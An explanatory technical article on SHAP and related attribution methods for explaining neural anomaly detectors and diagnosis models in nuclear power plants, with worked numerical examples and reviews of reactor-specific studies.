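# SHAP and related explanation methods for neural anomaly detectors in nuclear power plants

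## How neural networks came to watch reactor instruments

A neural anomaly detector for a nuclear power plant learns what the plant's instrument readings look like in normal operation and flags new readings that do not fit. A diagnosis model identifies the abnormal event or accident under way. Both can take in hundreds of signals at once, and neither gives a reason for its output. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to supply the reason with attribution methods, which score each input signal by how much it contributed to the output. The best known is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. It is still unclear how much these scores help operators and how often they point to the wrong signal.

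### The reactor and its operators

Most of this work concerns the pressurized water reactor, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the reactors in service at the end of 2021, according to *Fault Diagnosis Techniques for Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a review from Tsinghua University. Water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where it flows through many narrow tubes. Water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine. The first circuit is called the primary system and the second the secondary system. Only the tube walls separate them, and as long as the walls hold, the secondary water contains little or no radioactive material. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water and steam, controls the pressure of the primary system with electric heaters and a cold spray. Its water level rises when the primary coolant warms and expands,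 and falls when the coolant cools and contracts. Another system continuously draws off about 75 gallons of coolant a minute for cleaning, a flow called letdown, according to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Charging pumps return water to the primary system to keep the pressurizer level at its set value.

The signals that operators watch follow from this layout. They include pressurizer pressure and level, coolant temperature before and after the core, neutron flux (a measure of reactor power), charging and letdown flows, the level and pressure in each steam generator, feedwater and steam flows, and radiation at various points.

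The crew usually learns of a disturbance from an alarm, which goes off when a reading passes a fixed limit. The crew then compares the alarms and readings with the entry conditions of the plant's abnormal operating procedures and opens the procedure that matches. This can take a long time. The APR-1400, a large South Korean design, has 82 such procedures with 224 sub-procedures and more than 200 entry conditions. One fault can set off several alarms, and different faults can share symptoms.

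An abnormal event in this sense is a disturbance, such as a leaking valve, a failing pump or a false instrument reading, that the crew tries to correct before it forces a shutdown. In an accident, the protection system shuts the reactor down by inserting the control rods (a SCRAM, or trip), for example when pressurizer pressure falls to a preset limit. The crew then turns to the emergency operating procedures. The APR-1400 has only seven of these, and finding the right one takes a few minutes. In a task analysis of the first procedure a crew follows in an accident, Jung counted nine steps that check the plant's safety functions and two that determine the next procedure. A diagnosis aid would therefore seem more useful before a trip than after one, although much of the research has used accidents as test cases.

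Three accidents recur in the later studies. In a loss-of-coolant accident, primary water escapes through a break in the primary system, typically into the containment building around the reactor. In a steam generator tube rupture, primary water leaks through a broken tube into the secondary system, carrying radioactivity with it. In a main steam line break, steam escapes from the secondary side and draws extra heat from the primary coolant, which shrinks as it cools. All three tend to lower the pressure and level in the pressurizer, so an operator has to tell them apart by radiation in the containment, radiation in the steam, or a collapse of steam pressure. An early expert system distinguished these three accidents and a loss of feedwater using nine if–then rules written from expert knowledge. Neural networks replaced the written rules with relations learned from data, and their diagnoses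 no longer came with reasons.

### The autoencoder and the diagnosis model

The standard neural anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. In a plant with n sensors, the inputs are the sensor readings at one moment, x₁ to xₙ. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns these readings into a shorter list of numbers, the code, which is held in a layer called the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into n values, x′₁ to x′ₙ. Because the code is shorter than the list of readings, the network cannot pass each reading through separately. It can rebuild them well only by using how they vary together, as coolant temperature and pressurizer level do.

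Training adjusts the network's internal weights until the average squared difference between the readings and the rebuilt values is as small as possible. The training data come from normal operation only. Afterwards the network receives new readings, rebuilds them, and the software computes the reconstruction error:

e = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²] / n

The network reproduces readings almost unchanged when they keep to the familiar relations but distorts those that break them, which raises e. The detector raises a flag when e exceeds a threshold, θ. Engineers set θ towards the upper end of the range of errors on normal data. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) did this for a research reactor at Purdue University in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*. A lower threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. Because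 real instruments are noisy, the errors from a mild fault can fall within the normal range, and then no threshold cleanly separates faulty readings from normal ones.

Many of these networks contain recurrent layers, either long short-term memory (LSTM) units or the simpler gated recurrent units (GRUs). These layers process a series one time step at a time, using learned gates to control what they carry forward from earlier steps. A model can therefore use a signal's history as well as its current value, so it can treat the same pressure reading as normal during a planned shutdown and abnormal at steady power.

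A diagnosis model may receive the same signals, but it outputs one score for each event on a fixed list. Training it requires enough recordings of every event on the list, each labelled with the event's name. An autoencoder needs no such labels and can flag a fault that nobody foresaw, though it cannot name the fault. A diagnosis model can name only the events on its list, so it will give an unfamiliar event one of those names unless its designers add a way to answer "none of these".

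### From chemical engineering to reactors

The design goes back to 1991, when Kramer, in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, trained a network with a bottleneck to reproduce its inputs. Kramer, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to compress data better than the usual tool, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds only linear relations between variables. Kramer argued that a network needs a further layer on each side of the bottleneck to capture curved relations, and that a network with the bottleneck alone often does no better than PCA. Kramer demonstrated the method on simulated data from a chemical reaction.

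Nuclear engineers adopted such "autoassociative" networks within a year or so, mainly to find instruments that had drifted out of calibration. Plant staff check calibration by hand during refuelling, and a network that estimates what each sensor should read could show which ones need calibration. Upadhyaya and Eryurek (1992), in *Application of neural networks for sensor validation and plant monitoring*, used operating data from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. Hines, Uhrig and Wrest (1998), in *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Signal Validation*, reported results from the Crystal River 3 power plant in Florida and a research reactor at Oak Ridge. At both sites, their networks could detect a drift of about 0.5% of an instrument's full range.

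The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered neural networks "inherently nondeterministic and not sufficiently predictable" for key safety functions such as monitoring sensor calibration, according to its 2008 *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*. Explaining individual alarms would not by itself have met this objection, because it concerned predictability.

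Outside the nuclear field, the method reappeared as the autoencoder. Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, applied it to artificial data and spacecraft telemetry and found subtle anomalies that linear PCA missed. Deeper networks and cheaper computing then brought it back to reactors. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, compared four methods, including an LSTM network and PCA, for reconstructing 239 simulated plant signals at different levels of malfunction.

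*Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications* (Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, is one of the few studies with real measurements. It used 12,188 readings from thermocouples on a furnace in a test facility. The readings had no labels, so the team added random spikes to 1% of them and marked the 101 largest disturbances as anomalies. The autoencoder found 97% of these. Of its flags, 76% were correct over the whole test and 98.9% during steady operation, because nearly all the false alarms came while the furnace was still settling. A much simpler statistical method, which splits a signal into trend, cycle and remainder, found 92% of the anomalies. The spikes were sudden and artificial, so the test shows little about how either method would handle a slow drift or a fault that spreads through many linked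 signals.

### Why the data come from simulators

Nuclear power plants run normally almost all of the time, so they produce many records of normal operation but few of faults. Operators won't deliberately cause an accident, such as a steam generator tube rupture, to collect training data. A diagnosis model needs many examples of each accident, so in practice these have to come from a simulator. An anomaly detector could learn from normal records alone, but researchers outside the industry seldom get access to plant data, and they still need faults to test the detector on. Many therefore use training simulators or computer codes such as RELAP5, which calculates how coolant and heat move through a plant.

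Simulation lets researchers vary the size of a leak or the severity of a malfunction and measure the smallest fault a detector can find. Because they introduce the fault themselves, they can also check an explanation against the known cause. But simulated signals tend to be too clean. Vasili and colleagues, who had access to more than 2,000 signals from Purdue's reactor, list noise, outliers and missing values among the defects of real records, and add that different operators handle the same situation differently. A detector trained on near-perfect data may treat some of these irregularities as faults. An attribution method would then rank the signals for the false alarm just as it would for a real one.

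### Ranking sensors by their own error

The oldest way to explain why an autoencoder flagged an anomaly is to sort the sensors by their contribution to the reconstruction error. The error is an average of one term per sensor, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², so an engineer can find the sensor with the largest term and inspect it, with no separate explanation method. In calibration work, the network's whole purpose was to make this comparison, because a large gap between a sensor's reading and its reconstructed value meant that the sensor had probably drifted.

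Every rebuilt value depends on every input because all the inputs pass through the same bottleneck, so one bad reading alters the code and shifts the rebuilt values of healthy sensors too. Suppose that three thermometers on the same pipe, A, B and C, always agree in normal operation. A very simple autoencoder computes a one-number code, 0.6 × A + 0.2 × B + 0.2 × C, and the decoder returns that number as the rebuilt value for all three. If they all read 300 °C, the code is 300 and the error is zero. The same holds at any other temperature on which they agree, so this network rebuilds normal data perfectly. If thermometer A fails and reads 310 °C while B and C still read 300 °C, the code becomes 186 + 60 + 60 = 306.

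| Thermometer | Reading (°C) | Rebuilt value (°C) | Difference (°C) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 310 | 306 | +4 | 16 |
| B (healthy) | 300 | 306 | −6 | 36 |
| C (healthy) | 300 | 306 | −6 | 36 |

The average error is about 29, compared with zero for normal data, so the flag is correct, but the ranking puts both healthy thermometers ahead of the broken one. With equal weights of one third, A would rank first, with a difference of 6.7 degrees, but B and C would still each appear to be off by 3.3. Training on normal data does not prevent the lopsided weights in this example, because any three weights that add up to one rebuild such data equally well.

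Engineers who monitored calibration had two measures for this problem, auto-sensitivity and cross-sensitivity. Auto-sensitivity is the share of a sensor's drift that reappears in its own rebuilt value, 0.6 for thermometer A. The visible error is the drift multiplied by (1 − auto-sensitivity), here 10 × 0.4 = 4 degrees. At an auto-sensitivity of one, the rebuilt value follows the fault completely and the sensor's own error stays at zero. Cross-sensitivity, or "spillover", is the share of the drift that appears in the rebuilt values of other sensors, here also 0.6. When signals share a common scale, a healthy sensor shows a larger error than the faulty one if the spillover onto it exceeds (1 − auto-sensitivity) of the faulty sensor.

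In a test with four artificial signals, the NRC review reports auto-sensitivities of 0.47 to 0.61 for the neural network and average cross-sensitivities of 0.13 to 0.41, the worst spillover of the three kinds of model compared. At these values, a drifting sensor would usually still rank first, though sometimes by a small margin. The four signals had few real dependencies on one another, and the review cautions against applying the comparison to other data.

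Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) describe the same difficulty in reactors. In *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, they point out that a large error in one sensor can spread to others, so finding the root cause from reconstruction errors takes an expert who knows the plant. Sorting the errors shows where the mismatch appears, but the operator wants to know which input produced it. Answering that requires changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the error. SHAP does this, so it can, in principle, attribute the errors of thermometers B and C to thermometer A.

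## How SHAP divides an autoencoder's alarm among sensors (2017 to 2021)

To find which reading produced an alarm, an engineer can reset one reading to a normal value, run the detector again and see how far the reconstruction error falls. The size of the fall depends on the other sensors' readings. When two readings look abnormal only in combination, resetting either one removes most of the error, so each appears to account for nearly all of it. SHAP addresses this problem with a method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gain from a joint effort among the players. The players join one after another, and a player's Shapley value is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. SHAP treats the sensors as the players and the model's output as the gain.

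### Three sensors and one alarm

For example, a detector with three sensors, A, B and C, might give an alarm score of 0.34. If all three sensors were at their baseline values, which represent normal operation, the score would be 0.02, so there is a rise of 0.32 to explain. The engineer runs the detector on every combination of current and baseline values for the three sensors.

| Sensors at their present readings | Alarm score |
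|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 |
| C | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.12 |
| B and C | 0.06 |
| A, B and C | 0.34 |

Resetting only A lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.06, a fall of 0.28. Resetting only B lowers it by 0.22, and resetting only C by 0.04. These falls total 0.54, far more than the 0.32 to be explained. Starting instead from the baseline and restoring only one sensor's reading raises the score by 0.08 for A, 0.04 for B and nothing for C, a total of only 0.12. Neither total equals 0.32 because A and B raise the score much more together than they do separately. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, neither A nor B could set off the alarm alone.

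Shapley's method starts with all sensors at baseline, switches them to their current readings one by one, and credits each sensor with the resulting change in the score. Three sensors can be switched in six different orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A, C, B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| B, A, C | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B, C, A | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
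| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.177** | **0.127** | **0.017** |

Each of the six orders leads from 0.02 to 0.34, so every row adds up to 0.32, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of sensor i, and M is the number of sensors. S is a group of sensors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of sensors in it. Σ sums over all such groups, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's output when the sensors in S have their present readings and all others have their baseline values. S ∪ {i} is S with sensor i added, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket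 is the fraction of all orderings of the sensors in which exactly those in S come before i.

For sensor A, the empty group has a weight of 1/3, the groups {B} and {C} have weights of 1/6 each, and {B, C} has a weight of 1/3. The weighted sum is 0.08/3 + 0.24/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.28/3 = 0.177.

The three scores do not show that the alarm came mainly from A and B acting together. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) defined "interaction values" that separate such joint effects from the rest. In this example, the joint effect of A and B is 0.17. The Shapley values split it evenly, so it contributes 0.085 to each score, nearly half of A's and two-thirds of B's. An operator who saw only the three scores might look for two separate faults.

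### Why Shapley values and not some other split

SHAP itself dates from 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered every method that explains an output as a fixed starting value plus one score for each input. They found that six existing methods had this form and asked what a good method of the kind should satisfy. They set three conditions:

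- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline value. In the example, 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32.
- Missingness: an input that is already missing gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, then the score of that input does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof takes the function v as given, so engineers must still choose which values stand in for an absent sensor. Two engineers who choose differently will get different scores that both satisfy the conditions.

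There is also some evidence that people find the split natural. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 online participants that a person's disease risk rose from 20 to 80 when the person had both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division, which is also the Shapley answer. Dividing points between two symptoms is much simpler than finding a failed valve among hundreds of signals, so we can infer little about operators from this result.

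### What "absent" means for a sensor

An autoencoder with 239 inputs needs 239 numbers, so a signal can't be left out the way a player can be left out of a game. To treat a signal as absent, the software replaces its reading with a baseline value and leaves the model unchanged. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared 24 algorithms for Shapley-based explanations and traced the differences to how the algorithms represent absent inputs and how they avoid the full calculation.

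The simplest baseline is a single set of values, such as each signal's average in normal operation. One drawback is that a signal equal to its baseline value always scores zero, because replacing it changes nothing. A more common choice is a set of many normal records, known as background data. The software fills in the omitted signals from each record in turn and averages the outputs. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that this is equivalent to calculating the scores against each record separately and averaging them.

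A SHAP score always explains why the output is higher for a given record than for the background data. Records of normal operation are the obvious background for an anomaly detector, but normal readings at full power differ from those during start-up, and a badly chosen background can shift credit to the wrong sensor.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition was more demanding. It used the expected output given the available readings, so the values filled in for the absent sensors should be plausible alongside those readings. In the earlier example of three thermometers on one pipe, thermometer A shows 310 °C, so this "conditional" definition calls for values near 310 °C for the absent thermometers B and C. Such values are hard to estimate because, with many continuous signals, hardly any past record matches the available readings. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggested a shortcut, which is to treat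 the signals as independent and draw the values for B and C without regard to A. Chen and colleagues call the results "marginal" Shapley values.

The two versions can disagree about correlated signals. Marginal values describe the model itself, so a signal the model does not use scores zero, while conditional values spread credit among signals that move together. Chen and colleagues cite a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index, yet conditional values gave the index a high score because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. The marginal version, however, tests the model on combinations of readings that could never occur. This matters more for anomaly detectors than for most other models, because they are built to react to unusual combinations.

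### Avoiding 2^M calculations

M sensors, each either present or absent, give 2^M combinations to evaluate. Three sensors require the eight runs in the first table, and ten require 1,024. For 51 sensors the number is about 2.3 quadrillion, which would take about 71 years at a million runs a second. For the 239 simulated signals in Kim and Zhang's study, the number has 72 digits. Every practical version of SHAP therefore either estimates the scores from a sample of combinations or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

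#### Kernel SHAP and LIME

Kernel SHAP works with any model because it only needs to feed in inputs and read the outputs. It adapts LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A linear formula can describe even a complicated model fairly well near a single input. The formula's coefficients serve as scores.

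LIME's inventors chose the weights by rule of thumb, and with those weights the scores need not add up to the change in the output. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. A group S gets the weight

w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C is the number of different groups of the same size as S. With ten sensors, a group of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a group of five has about 0.0014, or 70 times less. Groups in which almost every sensor is absent, or almost every sensor is present, count most. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, which means that the fitted line has to match those two outputs exactly. This is what guarantees that the scores add up.

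The three-sensor example is small enough to do by hand. The other six groups all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit then has a simple form. For each sensor, take the midpoint between its effect when it joins the baseline alone and its effect when it joins last:

- A: midway between 0.08 and 0.28, which is 0.18
- B: midway between 0.04 and 0.22, which is 0.13
- C: midway between 0.00 and 0.04, which is 0.02

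These add up to 0.33, which is 0.01 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 0.177, 0.127 and 0.017, the same values as before.

With more sensors, Kernel SHAP draws a random sample of groups and fits the line to those. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, used the number recommended in Lundberg's software, 2M + 2,048, which is 2,526 groups for 239 signals. If the background data contain 100 records, the model processes each group 100 times, once for each record. Because the groups are random, the scores vary somewhat from one calculation to the next. One remedy is to draw groups in pairs, so that whenever the sample contains {A}, it also contains {B, C}. This improves the estimates substantially, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024).

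#### TreeSHAP

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether pressurizer pressure is below a certain value. Many accurate classifiers add up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. Each final output of a tree depends only on the few signals tested along the path to it, so signal combinations that differ only in other signals give the same result and don't need to be evaluated separately. Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, which sends all combinations down the tree at once and tracks the proportion of combinations of each size that takes each branch.

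For T trees with up to L end points each, at most D questions on a path and M inputs, TreeSHAP's computation time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M. Lundberg and colleagues explained one output of a model with 1,000 trees, 100 inputs and up to ten questions per path in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP calculates the scores exactly, without sampling. It cannot explain an autoencoder, but it suits diagnosis models built from trees.

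#### Gradient SHAP

Neural networks allow another shortcut. One backward pass through a network computes the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope at the present readings alone can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there. A method called integrated gradients therefore moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their present values and averages the slopes along the way. An input's score is its average slope multiplied by its total change.

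The thermometer example, with its weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, shows why the averaging is necessary. When A rose from 300 to 310 °C while B and C stayed at 300, the average squared error rose from zero to 29.3. The slope with respect to A is zero at the baseline, so using that slope would attribute none of the increase to A. The slope at 310 °C is 5.87 per degree, and multiplying it by the ten degrees gives 58.7, twice the true change. The slope averaged along the path is 2.93 per degree, which gives the correct 29.3.

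Integrated gradients needs a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, removed this restriction with "expected gradients", on which gradient SHAP relies. The method repeatedly picks a random background record x′ and a random point on the path from it to the present readings x, and averages the results:

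φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to input i at x′ + α(x − x′))

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far along the path the point is. With enough samples, the scores add up to the difference between the current output and the average for the background data. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that with only one background record, the method reduces to a random estimate of integrated gradients.

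Expected gradients outperformed integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks using synthetic data with correlated inputs, though mostly by less than 4%. The scores that expected gradients gives the inputs are not exactly Shapley values, since the method changes all the inputs together instead of adding them one at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes gradient SHAP as approximate but requiring little computation, and Kernel SHAP as the default for arbitrary models.

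### Explaining the badly rebuilt signals one by one

SHAP's inventors had in mind models with a single output, such as a risk score or the probability of a class. An autoencoder has one output for every signal. Antwarg and colleagues proposed a way to deal with this in a 2019 preprint, and published a fuller evaluation in *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021). Their method has three steps:

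1. Sort the signals by reconstruction error and keep the few worst.
2. For each of these, use Kernel SHAP to explain the rebuilt value. Every input gets a score for how far it pushed that value up or down, compared with the background data.
3. Compare the rebuilt value with the actual reading. Inputs that pushed the rebuilt value away from the reading raised the error. Inputs that pushed it towards the reading offset part of the error.

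Suppose that in the thermometer example A reads 310 °C, B reads 300 °C and C reads 298 °C, with a baseline of 300 °C for each. The autoencoder returns 305.6 °C for all three. The method starts with C because it has the largest gap, 7.6 degrees, although A is the broken thermometer and has the smallest gap, 4.4 degrees. C's rebuilt value is 5.6 degrees above the baseline, and the scores divide this into +6 for A, 0 for B and −0.4 for C. Since the rebuilt value is higher than C's reading, A's upward push raised the error, and C's slightly low reading offset a little of it. An engineer who started with C would therefore trace the error to A.

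The main advantage over sorting the errors is that the display pairs a poorly reconstructed signal with the signals that raised its error, so an engineer can check whether the connection makes physical sense. Because the method uses Kernel SHAP, it also works on any autoencoder without access to its internal structure.

The SHAP scores can fail to identify the faulty sensor, though. Suppose the network gave A no weight and rebuilt all three values from the average of B and C. If A reads 310 °C and the others read 300 °C, the rebuilt values are all 300 °C, equal to the baseline. The method would pick A in the first step because only A has an error. But the scores for A's rebuilt value would all be zero, because that value matches the baseline and the error comes entirely from A's reading. An engineer therefore needs to see the original errors alongside the SHAP scores.

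In one of several tests by Antwarg and colleagues, domain experts evaluated the method's explanations for anomalies in real data, and the explanations helped them understand the anomalies better. Their approval shows that the explanations are plausible, but a plausible explanation may not reflect what the model used. To check correctness, the team used a "perfect" autoencoder as the ground truth, so they knew which features a correct explanation should name, and the method named exactly those features.

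On real data, the team found their explanations more robust than LIME's, meaning that similar inputs received more similar explanations. This matters in a control room because operators could not use a ranking that changed with every small fluctuation in a signal. Changing the features that the method selected also reduced the anomaly score more than changing those chosen by other methods. This result resembles a deletion test and is good evidence that the explanations reflect the model. It cannot show that the selected features were the root cause, since changing a symptom can also lower the score.

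### Explaining the total error

SHAP can instead treat the alarm score as the single output and divide it directly. In the original thermometer example, with A at 310 °C and the others at 300 °C, the total error is 29.3 and SHAP assigns all of it to A. This approach also handles the blind spot just described, where the total error is 33.3 and SHAP again assigns all of it to A. B and C receive zero in both cases because they equal their baseline values.

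The two approaches are closely related because Shapley values are additive, meaning that the scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of the scores for each output. Explaining each signal's squared error separately and averaging the scores would therefore give the same result as explaining the total. Antwarg's method differs in that it explains rebuilt values instead of squared errors and keeps a separate list for each badly rebuilt signal. With 239 signals, ten such lists contain 2,390 scores, against 239 for the total error. The single list is quicker to read, but it does not show which relation between the signals no longer holds.

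Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the total-error approach improves on sorting the errors. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), for which conditional expectations can be calculated exactly. The data described cars sold in 2004 by 11 features, such as weight, engine size and fuel economy. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one feature of one car with the highest value in the test data and checked whether that feature ranked first. A second series of trials used the lowest value.

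| Test | Sorting the errors | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value inserted, altered feature ranked first | 32% | 48% |
| Highest value inserted, altered feature in the top three | 61% | 80% |
| Lowest value inserted, altered feature ranked first | 27% | 48% |
| Lowest value inserted, altered feature in the top three | 47% | 71% |

This is a clear improvement, but the wrong feature still received the highest score in more than half of the trials. Some of the altered cars may have been barely abnormal, for example when a heavy car received the weight of a slightly heavier one. On ten standard anomaly detection datasets, the Shapley values and the raw errors mostly agreed, with typical correlations between 0.76 and 0.98, so an engineer would often have learned much the same from the raw errors alone.

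Takeishi also questioned Antwarg's use of Kernel SHAP, because it assumes that the signals are independent. An autoencoder can detect anomalies only because the signals depend on one another, so the assumption is false whenever the detector works. Conditional values do not fully solve the problem because, as Takeishi and Kawahara noted, an anomaly usually lies outside the range of the normal data, where there is no realistic way to estimate which values should accompany it. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) showed that when two sensors are dependent, a Shapley-based test can even identify the healthy one as anomalous.

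Takeishi and Kawahara's own solution was to drop the fixed baseline. For each group of sensors, their method keeps that group's current readings and searches for nearby values of the other sensors that make the anomaly score as low as possible. The lowest score it finds is v(S), the part of the anomaly that remains after this adjustment. If the group contains only thermometer A, which reads 310 °C, the search can move B and C up towards 310 °C as well, and the score falls almost to zero. This is because a reading of 310 °C is abnormal only when the other thermometers differ from it. The method needs an extra search for each sensor, but keeps this manageable by reusing the results for larger groups. Takeishi and Kawahara consider it practical for up to about 500 inputs.

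Most applied work has stayed with ordinary Kernel SHAP. Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, used it on the total error of an autoencoder that monitored computer network traffic. They trained a new autoencoder on only the 30 features with the highest scores on attack traffic, and did not show the scores to anyone. The new autoencoder was 94% accurate, better than an autoencoder trained on all the features and one trained without strongly correlated features. Since the attacks in their data were all of one kind, the selected features may not suit other attacks.

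Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025) studied a closer parallel to a reactor, a water treatment testbed in Singapore, in *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*. The testbed has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, and records all of them once a second. Its public dataset includes 41 staged attacks in which someone falsified readings or commands. Oswal and colleagues trained an autoencoder on windows of 12 consecutive readings from normal operation, and it detected 31 of the attacks. They then used Kernel SHAP to divide the total error of the flagged windows among the inputs.

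In one attack, the intruder set a chemical analyser's reading to a false value, which caused a pump to shut down and the water quality to change. SHAP gave the analyser the highest average score, about 14 times that of the pump, so in this case it separated the false signal from its consequence. In another attack, on three devices at once, those three devices had the highest scores. These results are encouraging, but Oswal and colleagues describe only these two cases in detail and do not report how often the highest score matched the attacked device across all 31.

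In the same study, using Kernel SHAP to explain one window of 612 inputs (12 readings from each of 51 devices) took about 9,400 runs of the model and 40 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, by the team's count. An operator dealing with a slow leak could wait that long, but the plant would have recorded 40 new sets of readings in the meantime. Treating all the readings from one sensor as a single player reduces the computation, and Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, found this faster than standard SHAP on data from the same plant.

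## The first reactor diagnosis systems with SHAP explanations (from 2020)

Computing time was less of a problem for one of the earliest reactor systems with SHAP explanations, developed at Chosun University in South Korea, because it applied SHAP to decision trees, which TreeSHAP can explain exactly and quickly. *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yun and colleagues, December 2020) presented a first version, and *A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2022) described the developed one. In the developed version, autoencoders check whether the plant's condition is familiar and whether it is normal, and a classifier called LightGBM identifies the event.

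The group argues that having to match signal trends to one of more than 200 abnormal scenarios in a hurry makes operators more likely to err. Park's master's thesis on the same system, *설명 가능한 인공지능을 활용한 원전 통합 비정상 진단 시스템 개발* (2021), adds that stress contributes to such errors and that a false diagnosis can let the plant go out of control. An automatic diagnosis would help, but an operator who is told only which accident has occurred does not know how the model reached that result, which in the group's view "makes AI completely unreliable". The group expected explanations to raise operators' trust and a clear display to reduce errors, but the 2020 paper reports no trial with operators.

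### Twenty events and six steps

The data came from the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which models a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor with three coolant loops. The group went through a database of incidents at South Korean plants and chose 20 abnormal events to simulate. In six of them, an instrument channel for pressurizer pressure, pressurizer level or steam generator level fails and reads falsely high or low. Five are leaks or ruptures, including a leaking steam generator tube. The rest include control rods that fall or keep moving, pressurizer valves that open, and a charging pump that stops. The group then listed the symptoms expected in each event and used the 46 signals involved as inputs.

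Park and colleagues process these signals in six steps:

1. An autoencoder trained on known conditions checks whether the readings resemble its training data. If they do not, the diagnosis stops there.
2. A second autoencoder, trained only on normal operation, checks whether the plant is in an abnormal state.
3. LightGBM picks one of the 20 events.
4. The software runs a further autoencoder trained only on the chosen event. There are 20 of these, one for each event, and a low reconstruction error confirms the diagnosis.
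5. If–then rules check whether the symptoms expected in that event are present.
6. SHAP calculates how much each signal contributed to the diagnosis.

The group used the same kind of threshold for all the autoencoders, set from the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction error to cover 99.7% of the training cases. The 2020 version used LSTM layers, and the 2022 version used the simpler GRUs. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

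The group's worked example is an open power-operated relief valve (PORV) on the pressurizer. The valve lets out steam when the pressure is too high. If it opens at the wrong time or fails to close, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plant loses coolant and the pressure falls. In the simulated event, LightGBM correctly picked "pressurizer PORV opening" from the list of 20, and a four-panel display showed the results of all six steps.

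The first panel shows the time, the reactor power, the event's number and name, and alarm tiles for the checks in steps 1, 2 and 4. It also lists the event's expected symptoms and marks in red those that are present. The second panel plots the signals behind these symptoms, so the operator can follow them in real time. The third panel uses SHAP to show which signals contributed to the diagnosis, with those that contributed at least 10% at the top and those that contributed 1% to 10% below. The fourth panel is a table with more detail on the same signals. Individual SHAP scores can be negative, and the group does not explain how it converted them into percentages.

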